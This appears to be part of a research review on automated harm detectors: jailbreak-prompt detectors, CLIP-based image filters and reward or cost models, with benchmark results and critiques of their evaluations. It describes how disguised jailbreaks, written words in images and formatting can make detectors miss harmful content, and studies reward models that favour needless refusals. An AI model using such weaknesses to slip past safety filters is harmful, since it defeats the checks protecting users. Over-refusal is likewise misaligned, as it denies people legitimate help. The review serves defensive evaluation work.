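| JailbreakBench (varied harmful requests) | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14–21% |
| Aegis 2.0 (broad mix of unsafe content) | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 5–6% |

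Translation made detection somewhat worse, but the kind of prompt mattered far more. Changing the embedding model did not help, as all three that Alanova and colleagues tried had a recall between 1.7% and 7.3% on Aegis 2.0. Even on new prompts from the same dataset as its stored examples, the detector missed three quarters of the attacks at this threshold.

Alanova and colleagues also report that on this first dataset the filter cut successful attacks on three chatbots by 96% on average. That is hard to reconcile with a recall of about a quarter. It fits better with the much looser setting described earlier, at which the detector also flagged most harmless English prompts.

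*Reflex-Guard* uses a probe instead of a similarity detector, and its main results are much stronger. It trained seven kinds of small classifier on 384-dimensional embeddings of 13,000 harmful prompts and 13,000 harmless ones. The best classifier had a recall of 95.9%, a precision of 95.2% and an F1 score of 0.955. The harmful test prompts came from three collections that were absent from training, which is a strength of the design. But the harmless prompts all came from AlpacaEval, in both training and testing. The classifier could therefore do well partly by learning what AlpacaEval prompts look like, and the test doesn't measure how often it would flag harmless prompts from other sources.

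The detector also missed all 60 prompts in one group of disguised attacks, which wrap a harmful request in a research or teaching scenario. The paper recommends lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 when such attacks are likely, because it found that none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. But the precision it reports at 0.25 implies more than 100 false alarms among those prompts. The two results contradict each other, so the false-alarm rate at the lower threshold is unknown.

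The paper's summary reports 95.9% recall alongside a time of 37.6 milliseconds, but the two numbers come from different classifiers. With all overheads included, the most accurate classifier averaged 70 milliseconds per prompt, and one prompt in a hundred took more than 460 milliseconds. The baselines are Llama Guard 2, with 95.2% recall at 255 milliseconds, and a method called SafeDecoding, with 93.1% recall at 723 milliseconds. The developers took the baseline figures from earlier papers and did not rerun either system on the same prompts or hardware, so the comparison gives rough evidence about speed and almost none about accuracy.

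### Prompts from an unfamiliar source

A stricter test is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. The input to its probes was a chatbot model's internal state at the end of the user's prompt. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn, and to about 0.83 and 0.85 on two smaller models. When HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was left out, the probe caught only 43% of it.

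Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can often classify a prompt correctly by detecting which dataset it came from. Fomin trained a second classifier on the same internal states to predict each prompt's dataset, and it was right 89% of the time.

Two of the datasets also appear to be in the study by Alanova and colleagues. Fomin's probe lost only about one point of accuracy when the templated set, on which their detector had an AUC of 0.993, was left out of training. It lost 25 points when the dataset that supplied their stored prompts was left out. The templated set was easy for two quite different detectors, so a high score on it reflects the dataset at least as much as the method.

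Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built a detector that is partly a similarity detector and partly a probe. They retrained a text embedding model on labelled prompts, so that harmful prompts moved closer to each other and away from harmless ones. They then divided each class into 4 to 12 clusters and stored each cluster's centre. The detector classifies a new prompt mainly by whether a harmful or a harmless centre is nearer, so it compares two similarities, as Q16 does for pictures.

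With the retrained embedding model, accuracy was 94% and 95% on two prompt collections, up from about 79% with the original model. On a dataset other than the one used for retraining, average accuracy fell to 72%, with a false positive rate of 33%. Two of the 12 combinations of training and test data shared some prompts. Without those two combinations, average accuracy was 68%. Labelling every prompt harmful would be right 52% to 63% of the time on the remaining test sets.

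Qiu and Li's detector scored 95% on the WildJailbreak dataset, compared with 71% for Llama Guard 3, but only after retraining on WildJailbreak's own labels, which Llama Guard had not been trained on. Versions of the detector retrained on two unrelated datasets scored 64% and 61% on WildJailbreak, below Llama Guard.

Probes that screen one chatbot's answers can also be less accurate on another's. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), probes trained on one chatbot's answers reached an F1 score of 0.89 on that chatbot and at best 0.68 on the others. Recall held up, but precision fell to about 0.55. Precision could have fallen partly because a smaller share of the other chatbots' answers were harmful.

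*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses no harmful examples. It flags texts that lie far from a set of about 40,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. At a threshold that catches 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval dataset, it flagged 2.0% of safe texts, while the best competing system flagged 75.2%. But the offensive texts are social media posts and the safe texts were more chatbot prompts, so the detector could do very well just by telling a tweet from an instruction. The paper also reports 75% fewer false refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, which is better evidence because those prompts resemble the harmful ones.

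### Subject, intent and symbols

An embedding mostly represents what a picture or text is about. This is enough to detect harm when the subject itself is harmful, as with explicit nudity, or when an attack reuses familiar wording, but it helps much less when harmful and harmless items share a subject.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, held the subject fixed by testing detectors on prompts for which people had labelled one answer safe and another unsafe. One detector scored each answer by its similarity to the average embedding of known safe answers. With four embedding models, its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.55, about the same as guessing.

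The reason is geometric. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe answers. Safe answers score higher on average only if

$$\mu_s \cdot \mu_s > \mu_u \cdot \mu_s,$$

and safe examples alone can't guarantee that. If $\mu_s$ were (0.6, 0.2) and $\mu_u$ were (0.8, 0), the two products would be 0.40 and 0.48, so unsafe answers would look more like the safe average than safe answers do. Using the difference $\mu_s - \mu_u$ as the reference fixes the direction, and it raised the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.74. That is still weak. On one of the two datasets, at a threshold meant to let 5% of unsafe answers through, this better detector accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe ones. Kadadekar also found that in the full datasets, without this control, the prompt alone can predict the label of the answer well. A detector can therefore earn a good score on such data by recognising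 risky topics.

Detectors make similar errors when wording doesn't match intent. One of Qiu and Li's test sets includes harmless conversations that use violent or toxic words. Given the whole conversation, their detector flagged 45% of these and none of the harmless conversations without such words. The disguised attacks that *Reflex-Guard* missed show the opposite error, because they had a harmful purpose but used respectable language.

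Detectors can miss images whose harm lies in a symbol. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V had classified as safe, including swastika tattoos and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme. A small detail such as a tattoo may be lost in the embedding of a whole photograph, and the caricature looks like an ordinary cartoon of a man to anyone who doesn't know its history. GPT-4V missed these images even though it does not reduce a picture to one similarity score.

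## Do reward models give harmful content low scores?

Reward models for chatbot answers usually give an unsafe answer a lower score than a safe answer to the same prompt. Image-preference scorers often do the opposite. In the main test of these scorers, PickScore, HPS and ImageReward all gave the higher score to the less safe picture more often than to the safer one. Training probably explains most of the difference. Language reward models are often trained on data that include comparisons about harm, while image-preference scorers are trained mainly to judge which picture fits a prompt and looks good.

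### Why the harmful picture can win

Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a bloody street fight" and gets two pictures, one with blood and one of two people arguing in the street. CLIP might give the first a similarity of 0.29 and the second 0.24, because the first fits the request better. CLIP was trained to measure how well an image matches a text, so it is a mistake to treat the higher score as a sign of a better, and therefore safer, picture.

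The Stable Diffusion filter treats high CLIP similarity as a reason to reject an image. A high CLIP score can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on whether the text describes what a user wants to see or what a developer wants to keep out.

Scorers trained on human choices, such as PickScore and HPS, have the same problem, because people were choosing between pictures made for a particular prompt. Someone who asked for gore may well prefer the gorier picture.

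### MJ-Bench and the treatment of ties

MJ-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests this directly. Each safety item has an instruction and two pictures, one safer than the other. For pictures of crime and of shocking or disgusting scenes, Chen and colleagues started with a public collection of inappropriate prompts. They used GPT-3.5 to remove the one or two most toxic words from each prompt, then generated one picture from the original and one from the milder version.

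For sexual and similar content, they worked in the other direction. They collected existing explicit pictures and used inpainting, which replaces part of a picture with generated content, to cover the explicit parts with something that suited the scene. The explicit content was obvious in some pictures and took up only a small area in others. Human experts checked the pairs.

A scorer was right if it gave the safer picture the higher score by more than a set margin. Smaller differences counted as ties. Chen and colleagues published two accuracies for each scorer, one that leaves out ties and one that counts them as errors. Together these give the approximate shares of right answers, ties and wrong answers. The first column below is also the accuracy with ties counted as errors.

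| Scorer | Preferred safer picture | Tie | Preferred less safe picture | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.7% | 62% | 25% | 33.3% |
| HPS | 18.8% | 54% | 27% | 41.3% |
| ImageReward | 24.9% | 36% | 39% | 38.7% |
| PickScore | 37.2% | 12% | 51% | 42.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 44.0% | 33% | 23% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 65% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra | 13.1% | 86% | 1% | 95.1% |

Whether PickScore or GPT-4o does better depends on how ties are counted. If ties count as errors, PickScore scores 37.2% and GPT-4o 35.3%, and BLIP-2, another image-text model, scores higher than both. If ties are excluded, GPT-4o scores 100% and PickScore 42.2%. PickScore gave the less safe picture the higher score in about half of all pairs. GPT-4o never did, but it rated about two thirds of the pairs as equal.

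A reasonable compromise is to give half a point for each tie, which is what a random guess would earn on average. GPT-4o then scores 68% and BLIP-2 60%, while CLIP, HPS, ImageReward and PickScore score between 43% and 46%. These four score below chance (50%) however one counts the ties.

Accuracy below 50% also suggests that a scorer responds to the harmful content, or to something that goes with it. If CLIP could not tell the two pictures apart, it would be right about half the time. Reversing its score would raise its accuracy on these pairs to 67%, but would also penalise every picture that matches a harmless prompt.

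Prompt matching may not be the whole explanation, because BLIP-2 also rates how well a picture fits a text, yet it did better than chance. Inpainting can also leave visible traces, and HPS may have given some of the safer pictures lower scores because of them. In MJ-Bench's separate test of image quality, HPS preferred the undamaged picture in 93.5% of the untied pairs.

Chen and colleagues also trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six of the judges and asked people to rank the results for safety, with 1 being the safest. The copy trained on HPS feedback came last, with an average rank of 2.39, close to the 2.35 of a copy trained on feedback from an open vision-language model. The copy trained on Gemini Ultra's feedback came first, at 1.64, even though Gemini Ultra had tied on most pairs in the benchmark. For training, frequent ties seem to be less of a problem than frequent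 wrong preferences.

### Newer tests with pictures

A reward model can learn to prefer the safer picture if its training covers safety. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes LLaVA-Reward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score pictures for prompt match, visual flaws and safety. On the MJ-Bench safety pairs, its larger version chose the safer picture 93.6% of the time when ties were excluded and 59.2% when they counted as errors. Counting each tie as half correct gives about 78%, ten points above GPT-4o. The poor results of PickScore and ImageReward therefore come from what they were trained to score rather than from reducing each picture to a single score.

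Few benchmarks of multimodal reward models test safety. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes four that grade whole outputs, and only MJ-Bench and *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) test it. *Multimodal RewardBench* covers models that answer questions about pictures.

Half of its safety items show a person and ask something that appearance can't settle, such as whether the person is rich or poor, so the right answer is "unclear". The other half show a meme, and the judge has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it is mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of eight models on the memes, but was right only 60.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 94.5% of the questions about people.

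These results have limited bearing on reward models. All eight were general models prompted as judges, because few trained reward models for this task were publicly available. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The benchmark also has no explicit pictures or dangerous requests. The meme result still fits the earlier finding that detectors often miss hateful symbols.

*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) provides a more direct test than earlier data. It uses the BeaverTails-V dataset to pair a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question about the same picture. Its test set has 179 pairs across 20 kinds of harm, or about nine pairs per kind, which is too few to show which harms a reward model misses.

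### Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt

The evidence for language is stronger. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested five leading reward models on 1,183 prompts from a synthetic safety dataset, each paired with one safe and one unsafe answer. A model was right if it scored the safe answer higher, so guessing would be right half the time. They also tested the models on short stories in which a character either follows or breaks a social norm, and on ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments.

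| Reward model | Safety pairs | Social norms | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

All five models did far better than chance on safety, but even the best scored the unsafe answer higher in about one pair in thirteen. The ranking did not follow model size, since Skywork-8B did better than a model with almost nine times as many parameters. Eurus-RM-7B was the worst of the five on safety but the best on social norms, so performance on one kind of moral question does not reliably predict performance on another.

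Four of the models did worst on discrimination out of the five risk categories. ArmoRM-8B and Eurus-RM-7B each got 38 of the 161 discrimination pairs wrong, and Skywork-8B got 23 wrong. The same four models were right on 90.5% to 96.4% of the pairs about information hazards. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that safety training carries over less well to discrimination than to harms that developers prohibit more explicitly. Their separate tests of stereotypes support this conclusion for gender and occupation, but not for race and religion.

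General benchmark scores help somewhat in choosing a model. Across 24 models, scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with accuracy on the safety pairs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the five models in the table, came second on safety.

### The wording of the prompt

The ETHICS results suggest that reward models may be unreliable for scoring text that is not an answer to a prompt. The utilitarianism part of ETHICS consists of pairs of short scenarios, and the right choice is the more pleasant one. Because a reward model needs a prompt, Ghazaryan and Dönmez put the same question before every scenario and scored the scenario as the answer. On the standard test set, INF-ORM-70B was right only 41.7% of the time.

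They then kept the same scenarios but changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, and INF-ORM-70B's accuracy rose by almost 28 points to 69.3%. The other four models scored between 69.3% and 78.7%. INF-ORM-70B's increase was larger than the 17-point gap between the best and worst of the five models with the original prompt.

The effect was even larger on short descriptions of everyday right and wrong. With properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B rose from 39.4% with the original question to 99.6% with a prompt that explained what to look for. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore warn against treating the low scores as evidence of poor ethical judgment.

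A reward model scores how well a text answers a prompt, and a description of a cruel act can be a good answer to some prompts. A forum post or product review has no prompt, so a moderator has to invent one to score it. On this evidence, the invented prompt can matter more than the choice of reward model.

### Do reward models favour needless refusals?

A harm detector should give a low score to a dangerous answer, but it should not give a high score to every refusal. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a process on a computer is unhelpful and makes no one safer. A reward model that gave every refusal a high score would still do very well on a test made up only of dangerous requests.

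*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of test. Its safety section has 450 prompts, each with one answer that at least partly declines to comply and three that comply. The reward model is right only if it gives the noncompliant answer the highest score, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most recent models refused correctly, so to get enough compliant answers, Malik and colleagues added models with little safety training and used simple instructions to make others comply.

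The 21 models that Malik and colleagues list as best overall also did well on safety, with accuracy ranging from 88.1% to 96.9%. A trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored highest. Four general models prompted as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, scored between 88.1% and 90.9%. Their providers' content filters may have blocked some of the requests, which would have lowered their scores. Newer models have since replaced all four.

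Two reward models of the same size and design can differ a good deal as harm detectors, depending on their preference data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting models on two datasets. Tulu has about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and Skywork has about 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. For each of the five smaller starting models, training on Skywork gave safety accuracy 5 to 9 points higher than training on Tulu.

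These numbers don't measure whether the models reward needless refusals. The noncompliant answer is always the right one, so a model that preferred every refusal to every other answer would score close to 100%. The labels can also be debatable. In the example Malik and colleagues print, the user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the refusal is labeled correct because of the health risks. They did, however, leave out several kinds of request on which people disagree about what a model should do.

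Both this test and the one by Ghazaryan and Dönmez included INF-ORM-70B. It picked the right answer out of four in 96.4% of cases here, but the right answer out of two in only 88.3% of cases there, even though a correct guess is more likely with two options. One possible reason is that reward models detect refusals easily but are less accurate when the safe and unsafe answers differ in less obvious ways.

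Older benchmarks did include harmless prompts where the refusal is the wrong choice. *RewardBench* (2024) has 250 such items, built from prompts with alarming words, alongside dangerous prompts where the refusal is the right choice. *RM-Bench* (2024) uses the same design. One of its harmless prompts asks how to kill an enemy in a video game, and one of its dangerous prompts asks how to make a bomb. A model that prefers every refusal would get all the dangerous prompts right and all the harmless ones wrong.

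Results for language models prompted as judges show why a test needs both harmless and dangerous prompts. In *CARMO* (2024), Llama 3.1 70B preferred the helpful answer on 98.0% of the harmless prompts, but preferred the refusal on only 83.8% of the dangerous prompts from the same source. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 95.2% on the harmless prompts and 96.8% on the dangerous ones. The dangerous prompts alone would have shown that Llama was the weaker judge, but not that it leaned towards compliance.

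Accuracy on fixed test items may also overstate how stable reward models' preferences are. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether these preferences hold when the items are changed in ways that resemble real use. On the safety items of both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, nearly all the models were at high risk of failing.

### Helpfulness and harm in one score

A general reward model has to express everything people like and dislike about an answer in one number. Suppose, for simplicity, that its score is an answer's helpfulness minus its harm. Here are three invented answers:

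| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan for a burglary | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Refusal to give the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useless reply to a tax question | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The reward model ranks the refusal above the burglary plan, so it would pass a pairwise test. But a detector that flags every score below −2 would flag the useless tax reply and miss the plan. With a threshold high enough to flag the plan, the detector would still flag the tax reply. So high pairwise accuracy does not guarantee that any single threshold will separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

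Pant ran into this problem when using a general reward model, with a threshold of −3, to measure how harmless a small language model was. Pant valued a continuous score partly because it lets the user choose the threshold.

Before any further training, the small model often produced empty, unfinished or irrelevant answers. The reward model gave these very low scores. Any answer that scored below −3 counted as harmful, even if it was empty and couldn't harm anyone. Pant acknowledges that this distorted some of the results.

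The averages show the same problem, with poor answers to harmless questions scoring similarly to answers to violent prompts. The untrained model's answers to 50 ordinary questions averaged −2.89, almost at the cut-off for harm. On 50 prompts containing the word "kill", "murder" or "rape", the average was −3.60.

Pant's comparison of training methods is fragile for the same reason. The share of answers counted as harmless was 42% before training, 48% after training on preferred answers and 36% after training on preference pairs. With 50 prompts, each six-point change comes from three answers. A third model, trained with both methods in turn, had a slightly higher harmless share than the untrained model (44%) but a slightly lower average score (−3.68). Whether it improved therefore depends on whether one counts answers below the threshold or averages the scores.

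Pant also found that in some pairs from the preference data, which had helped train the reward model too, the preferred answer was as harmful as the rejected one. A preference label records only which of two answers someone liked better, so if both explain how to hurt somebody, the reward model still learns to raise the score of one of them.

### Cost models

One solution is to train a separate model, usually called a cost model, on harm alone. A higher cost means more harm, so a detector flags answers above a threshold instead of below it. The best-known example is Safe RLHF, a training method from 2023. Labellers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the developers trained one model on each set of judgments. In the invented example above, a cost model would give the burglary plan a high cost and the other two answers low costs.

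The cost model in Safe RLHF learns from two kinds of label. Labellers say which of two answers is more harmful, and they also say whether each answer is harmful at all. Write $C(x,y)$ for the cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and suppose $y_1$ is the more harmful of two answers. The training penalty is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(x,y_2)\big),$$

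where $s_i$ is 1 if labellers called answer $i$ harmful and −1 if they called it harmless. The first term is the Bradley-Terry penalty again. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless answers below it.

This gives the scale a fixed point that an ordinary reward model lacks. For example, the label of a harmless answer with a cost of −2 adds about 0.13 to the penalty. If the model added 5 to every cost, the first term would not change, but this answer's cost would rise to 3 and its label would add about 3.05. Training would then push the cost back down. Zero is therefore a natural threshold, although the model can still put individual answers on the wrong side of it.

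*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further with a model that scores only safety. Its input is a written policy along with the conversation, and its score depends on how much more likely the model is to output "safe" than "unsafe" as a verdict on the last answer. The model is trained on both safe and unsafe labels and comparisons between stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule, which are meant to teach it degrees of severity.

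When Jiang and colleagues use the model to train a chatbot, they multiply its safety score by a separate model's helpfulness score. With invented numbers, a very helpful answer with a helpfulness score of 5 and a safety score of 0.1 gets 0.5, while a plain refusal that scores 1 on both gets 1. The two scores are also available separately, so a harm detector can use the safety score alone.

This model picked the safer answer in 76.3% of pairs from the Safe RLHF data in which people had preferred one answer because it was safer. Two purpose-trained classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, scored 59.4% and 59.0%, and a general Llama model prompted as a judge scored 64.2%. The comparison favours this model because it had trained on other pairs from the same collection. Labels about harm remove the confusion with helpfulness, but the model still got almost a quarter of the pairs wrong, so ranking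 two answers by how harmful they are remains difficult.

The written policy does not fully control the score either. In one test on answers that each violated a single category, the model labeled 84% unsafe under the full policy. That share fell only to about 72% when Jiang and colleagues deleted the rule an answer had broken, but to about 14% when they replaced it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content. The model still applies much of what it learned about harm in training, so an operator who wants it to accept certain content has to explicitly allow that content in the policy.

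## Which surface features change the scores?

A surface feature is anything about an item that can change without affecting how harmful the item is, such as a sign in the background of a photograph or bold type in an answer. Text in a picture can change CLIP's scores more than the object beside it does. In reward models, style strongly affects which of two ordinary answers scores higher, but it has much less effect on whether a dangerous answer scores higher than a refusal.

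A controlled pair is two items that differ in only one feature, so any difference in their scores must come from that feature. Suppose a filter gives a street photograph a similarity of 0.19 to a harmful concept, and 0.22 once someone adds a shop sign. The sign has added 0.03. The filter now flags the photograph if its threshold is 0.20, but not if it is 0.25. Qu and colleagues made controlled pairs by creating oil-painting and grid versions of photographs.

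### Written words in pictures

CLIP learned to read as a by-product of its training, since reading a shop sign helps a network find the right caption. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects with 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". For the control version, they covered the word with the colour of the note, so the note appears in both pictures. Each model then chose between the name of the object and the written word. The table gives the share of correct choices.

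| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained by OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION data | 99.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the version most common in safety filters, labeled images by the written word more often than by the object. Across 99 contrastive models, the written words lowered accuracy by about 26 points on average. Larger models did no better, but the training data mattered a lot. One CLIP design reached 88.7% accuracy when trained on an unfiltered collection and 71.2% when the developers had kept only image-text pairs with high CLIP similarity. LAION also selected its pairs this way.

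The test contains no harmful pictures and forces a choice between two labels, so it doesn't measure how many of a safety filter's verdicts would change. The word "nude" on a museum poster might raise a harmless photograph's score above the threshold, and an unrelated word might lower an explicit photograph's score below it. The Stable Diffusion filter's thresholds all lie within 0.04 of each other, so a small shift in score could be enough to change a verdict.

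In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce CLIP's errors on pictures with misleading words without retraining it. CLIP's attention heads are small units that gather information from different parts of a picture. The researchers identified heads that respond mainly to written text and stopped them from using information from the picture. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy on 1,000 photographs with misleading words rose from 55.1% to 70.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 81.5% to 81.1%.

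*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar correction also helps larger vision-language models answer questions about pictures that contain misleading text. Westerhoff and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of adding a warning about misleading text to the prompt, which made almost no difference. A more robust image encoder also did not make the vision-language model LLaVA more robust.

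The writing in an image is sometimes the harmful part, as with a hateful slogan on a banner. Such a slogan is not a surface feature, and a filter that ignores text would miss it. To catch it, an operator would do better to run a separate text detector on the words than to suppress the model's reading of text and rely on the picture alone.

### Negation

CLIP's text encoder places "no weapon" close to "weapon". In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) had CLIP pick the correct description of a photograph from four options. It was right 69.1% of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, but 6.8% of the time when it only said what was absent. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP does worse than guessing because it closely matches a wrong option such as "no tennis racket" to a photograph of a tennis racket.

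Part of the cause is the training data. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that 0.7% or less of training captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) adds that these captions often don't match their pictures. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found that larger CLIP models and the more recent SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better than the basic CLIP model.

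Several groups have retrained CLIP on captions with negations, but Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that most of these versions barely improve on the original. They ran image searches such as "a kitchen with no person" and had a model judge first whether the top result fitted the rest of the query, and then whether the unwanted object was absent.

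| Model | Fits the rest of the query | Also lacks the unwanted object |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| CLIP-CC12M | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% |

NegCLIP is barely an exception, because almost all of its gain came from matching the rest of the query better. Among the pictures that fitted the rest of the query, the unwanted object was absent in 86% for NegCLIP and 85% for the original model.

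CLIP's text encoder contains information about negation, since a simple classifier on its internal states could tell negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy. When Sammani and colleagues shifted those states in the direction of negation, the share of successful searches on a set of short queries rose from 44.9% to 54.3%.

Pokhrel and colleagues avoid asking CLIP about absence at all. They measure the evidence $e$ that the unwanted object is present and turn it into a score for absence by reflecting it around a reference value $c$:

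$$\text{score for absence} = 2c - e.$$

With a reference of 0.20, an image with strong evidence of a weapon (0.26) scores 0.14 for "no weapon", and one with weak evidence (0.15) scores 0.25. The full method raised a LAION-trained CLIP's accuracy on the four-option test from 24.8% to 82.4%. Its best version also uses the competing descriptions to set the reference, which a filter with a single stored concept cannot do.

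A standard similarity detector largely avoids this weakness with negation, because it stores "weapon" and treats a low score as no weapon. The problem arises when an operator stores "a person with no weapon" as the harmless alternative to "a person with a weapon", since the two descriptions may have nearly the same embedding. It also arises with exceptions such as "nudity, but not in medical images". Describing the harmless case in positive terms, such as "a medical photograph", is safer.

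### Relations and word order

CLIP's training does little to teach it the difference between "a man attacking a dog" and "a dog attacking a man", which contain the same words. According to Sammani and colleagues, a training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so recognising the words is usually enough to find the right picture. Researchers call this reliance on words regardless of their order "bag-of-words" behaviour.

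In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models register the details of a scene. They paired a true statement about a photograph with a false one that differed in a single object, attribute or relation, such as "chair" in place of "sofa". CLIP scored the true statement higher 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 94% for people. Putting the same detail into a longer caption lowered CLIP's accuracy by only about two more points, so most of its errors occurred even with short statements. The test replaces words rather than reordering them, so it is better evidence about relations than about word order.

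Retraining has helped a little. A retrained version called CE-CLIP gained six points on a standard benchmark but only about three on Gandhi and colleagues' simple statements, and it lost more accuracy than the original when the details appeared in a full caption. Newer encoders still have the problem. Across the 15 models in the study, which included SigLIP 2 and several recent generative models, accuracy on relations fell as captions contained more relations, and the same was true of objects and attributes.

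CLIP may give similar scores to a picture of one person threatening another with a knife and a picture of a cook handing a knife to a colleague, because both show two people and a knife. This limits how precise a stored description of prohibited content can be, but it matters little for a filter that stores single words such as "gore".

### Length, formatting and style in reward models

*RM-Bench* separates the effects of style and content on reward model scores. For each prompt, it has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three versions: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and bold type. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used it to test five reward models. The best of them, from the Skywork series, scored the right answer higher 88.4% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style and 73.7% when the styles were equal. When the wrong answer had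 the more elaborate style, accuracy dropped to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

Those figures combine chat, mathematics, code and safety. On safety alone, the same model averaged 95.9% across all style combinations. Even if all its safety errors occurred when the wrong answer was more elaborate, it would still have been right in about 88% of those cases. A refusal and a set of dangerous instructions differ so much in content that style rarely changes which one scores higher. However, *Reward Auditor* found instability on safety items, which is a reason for caution.

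Style can also cause a detector with a fixed threshold to make errors that a pairwise test would miss. Suppose the detector flags answers that score below −2. A plain set of dangerous instructions scores −2.5, and the same instructions with headings and bold type score −1.5. A refusal that scores +1 ranks above both versions, so a pairwise test would count two correct choices, but the detector would fail to flag the formatted version.

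### Inflated scores for particular chatbots

Zhu and colleagues also found that reward models score some chatbots' answers higher than human ratings of those chatbots justify. They compared average reward scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The two mostly matched, but a small model, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, sometimes scored above much stronger ones. The overvalued chatbots had all been trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between answers.

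Arena ratings predict how often one chatbot should beat another:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. If A is rated 100 points below B, it should win 36% of the time. If a reward model's scores imply 80% instead, because A's answers always lead by 1.39 points, subtracting about 1.96 from each of A's scores brings the figure down to 36%. CHARM finds such a correction, uses it to decide again which answer in each pair counts as better, and trains the reward model further on the new labels. Training on the uncorrected labels changed little, so the correction itself accounts for most of the gain.

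The table shows accuracy on *RM-Bench* before and after the correction. The last column covers comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Chat | Safety | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 68.7 → 73.9% | 95.9 → 95.8% | 47.5 → 49.3% |
| FsfairX | 62.5 → 64.5% | 90.4 → 90.0% | 44.9 → 45.4% |
| Mistral | 60.8 → 63.2% | 88.7 → 88.3% | 37.5 → 36.3% |
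| GRM | 63.6 → 66.2% | 89.1 → 89.3% | 49.6 → 48.3% |
| BTRM | 60.0 → 60.2% | 89.9 → 89.6% | 37.1 → 34.8% |

Chat accuracy rose for all five models, but safety accuracy barely changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes reward models more robust to style, and the Skywork model's scores varied less between styles afterwards. But in the hardest comparisons, accuracy rose for two of the five models and fell for three.

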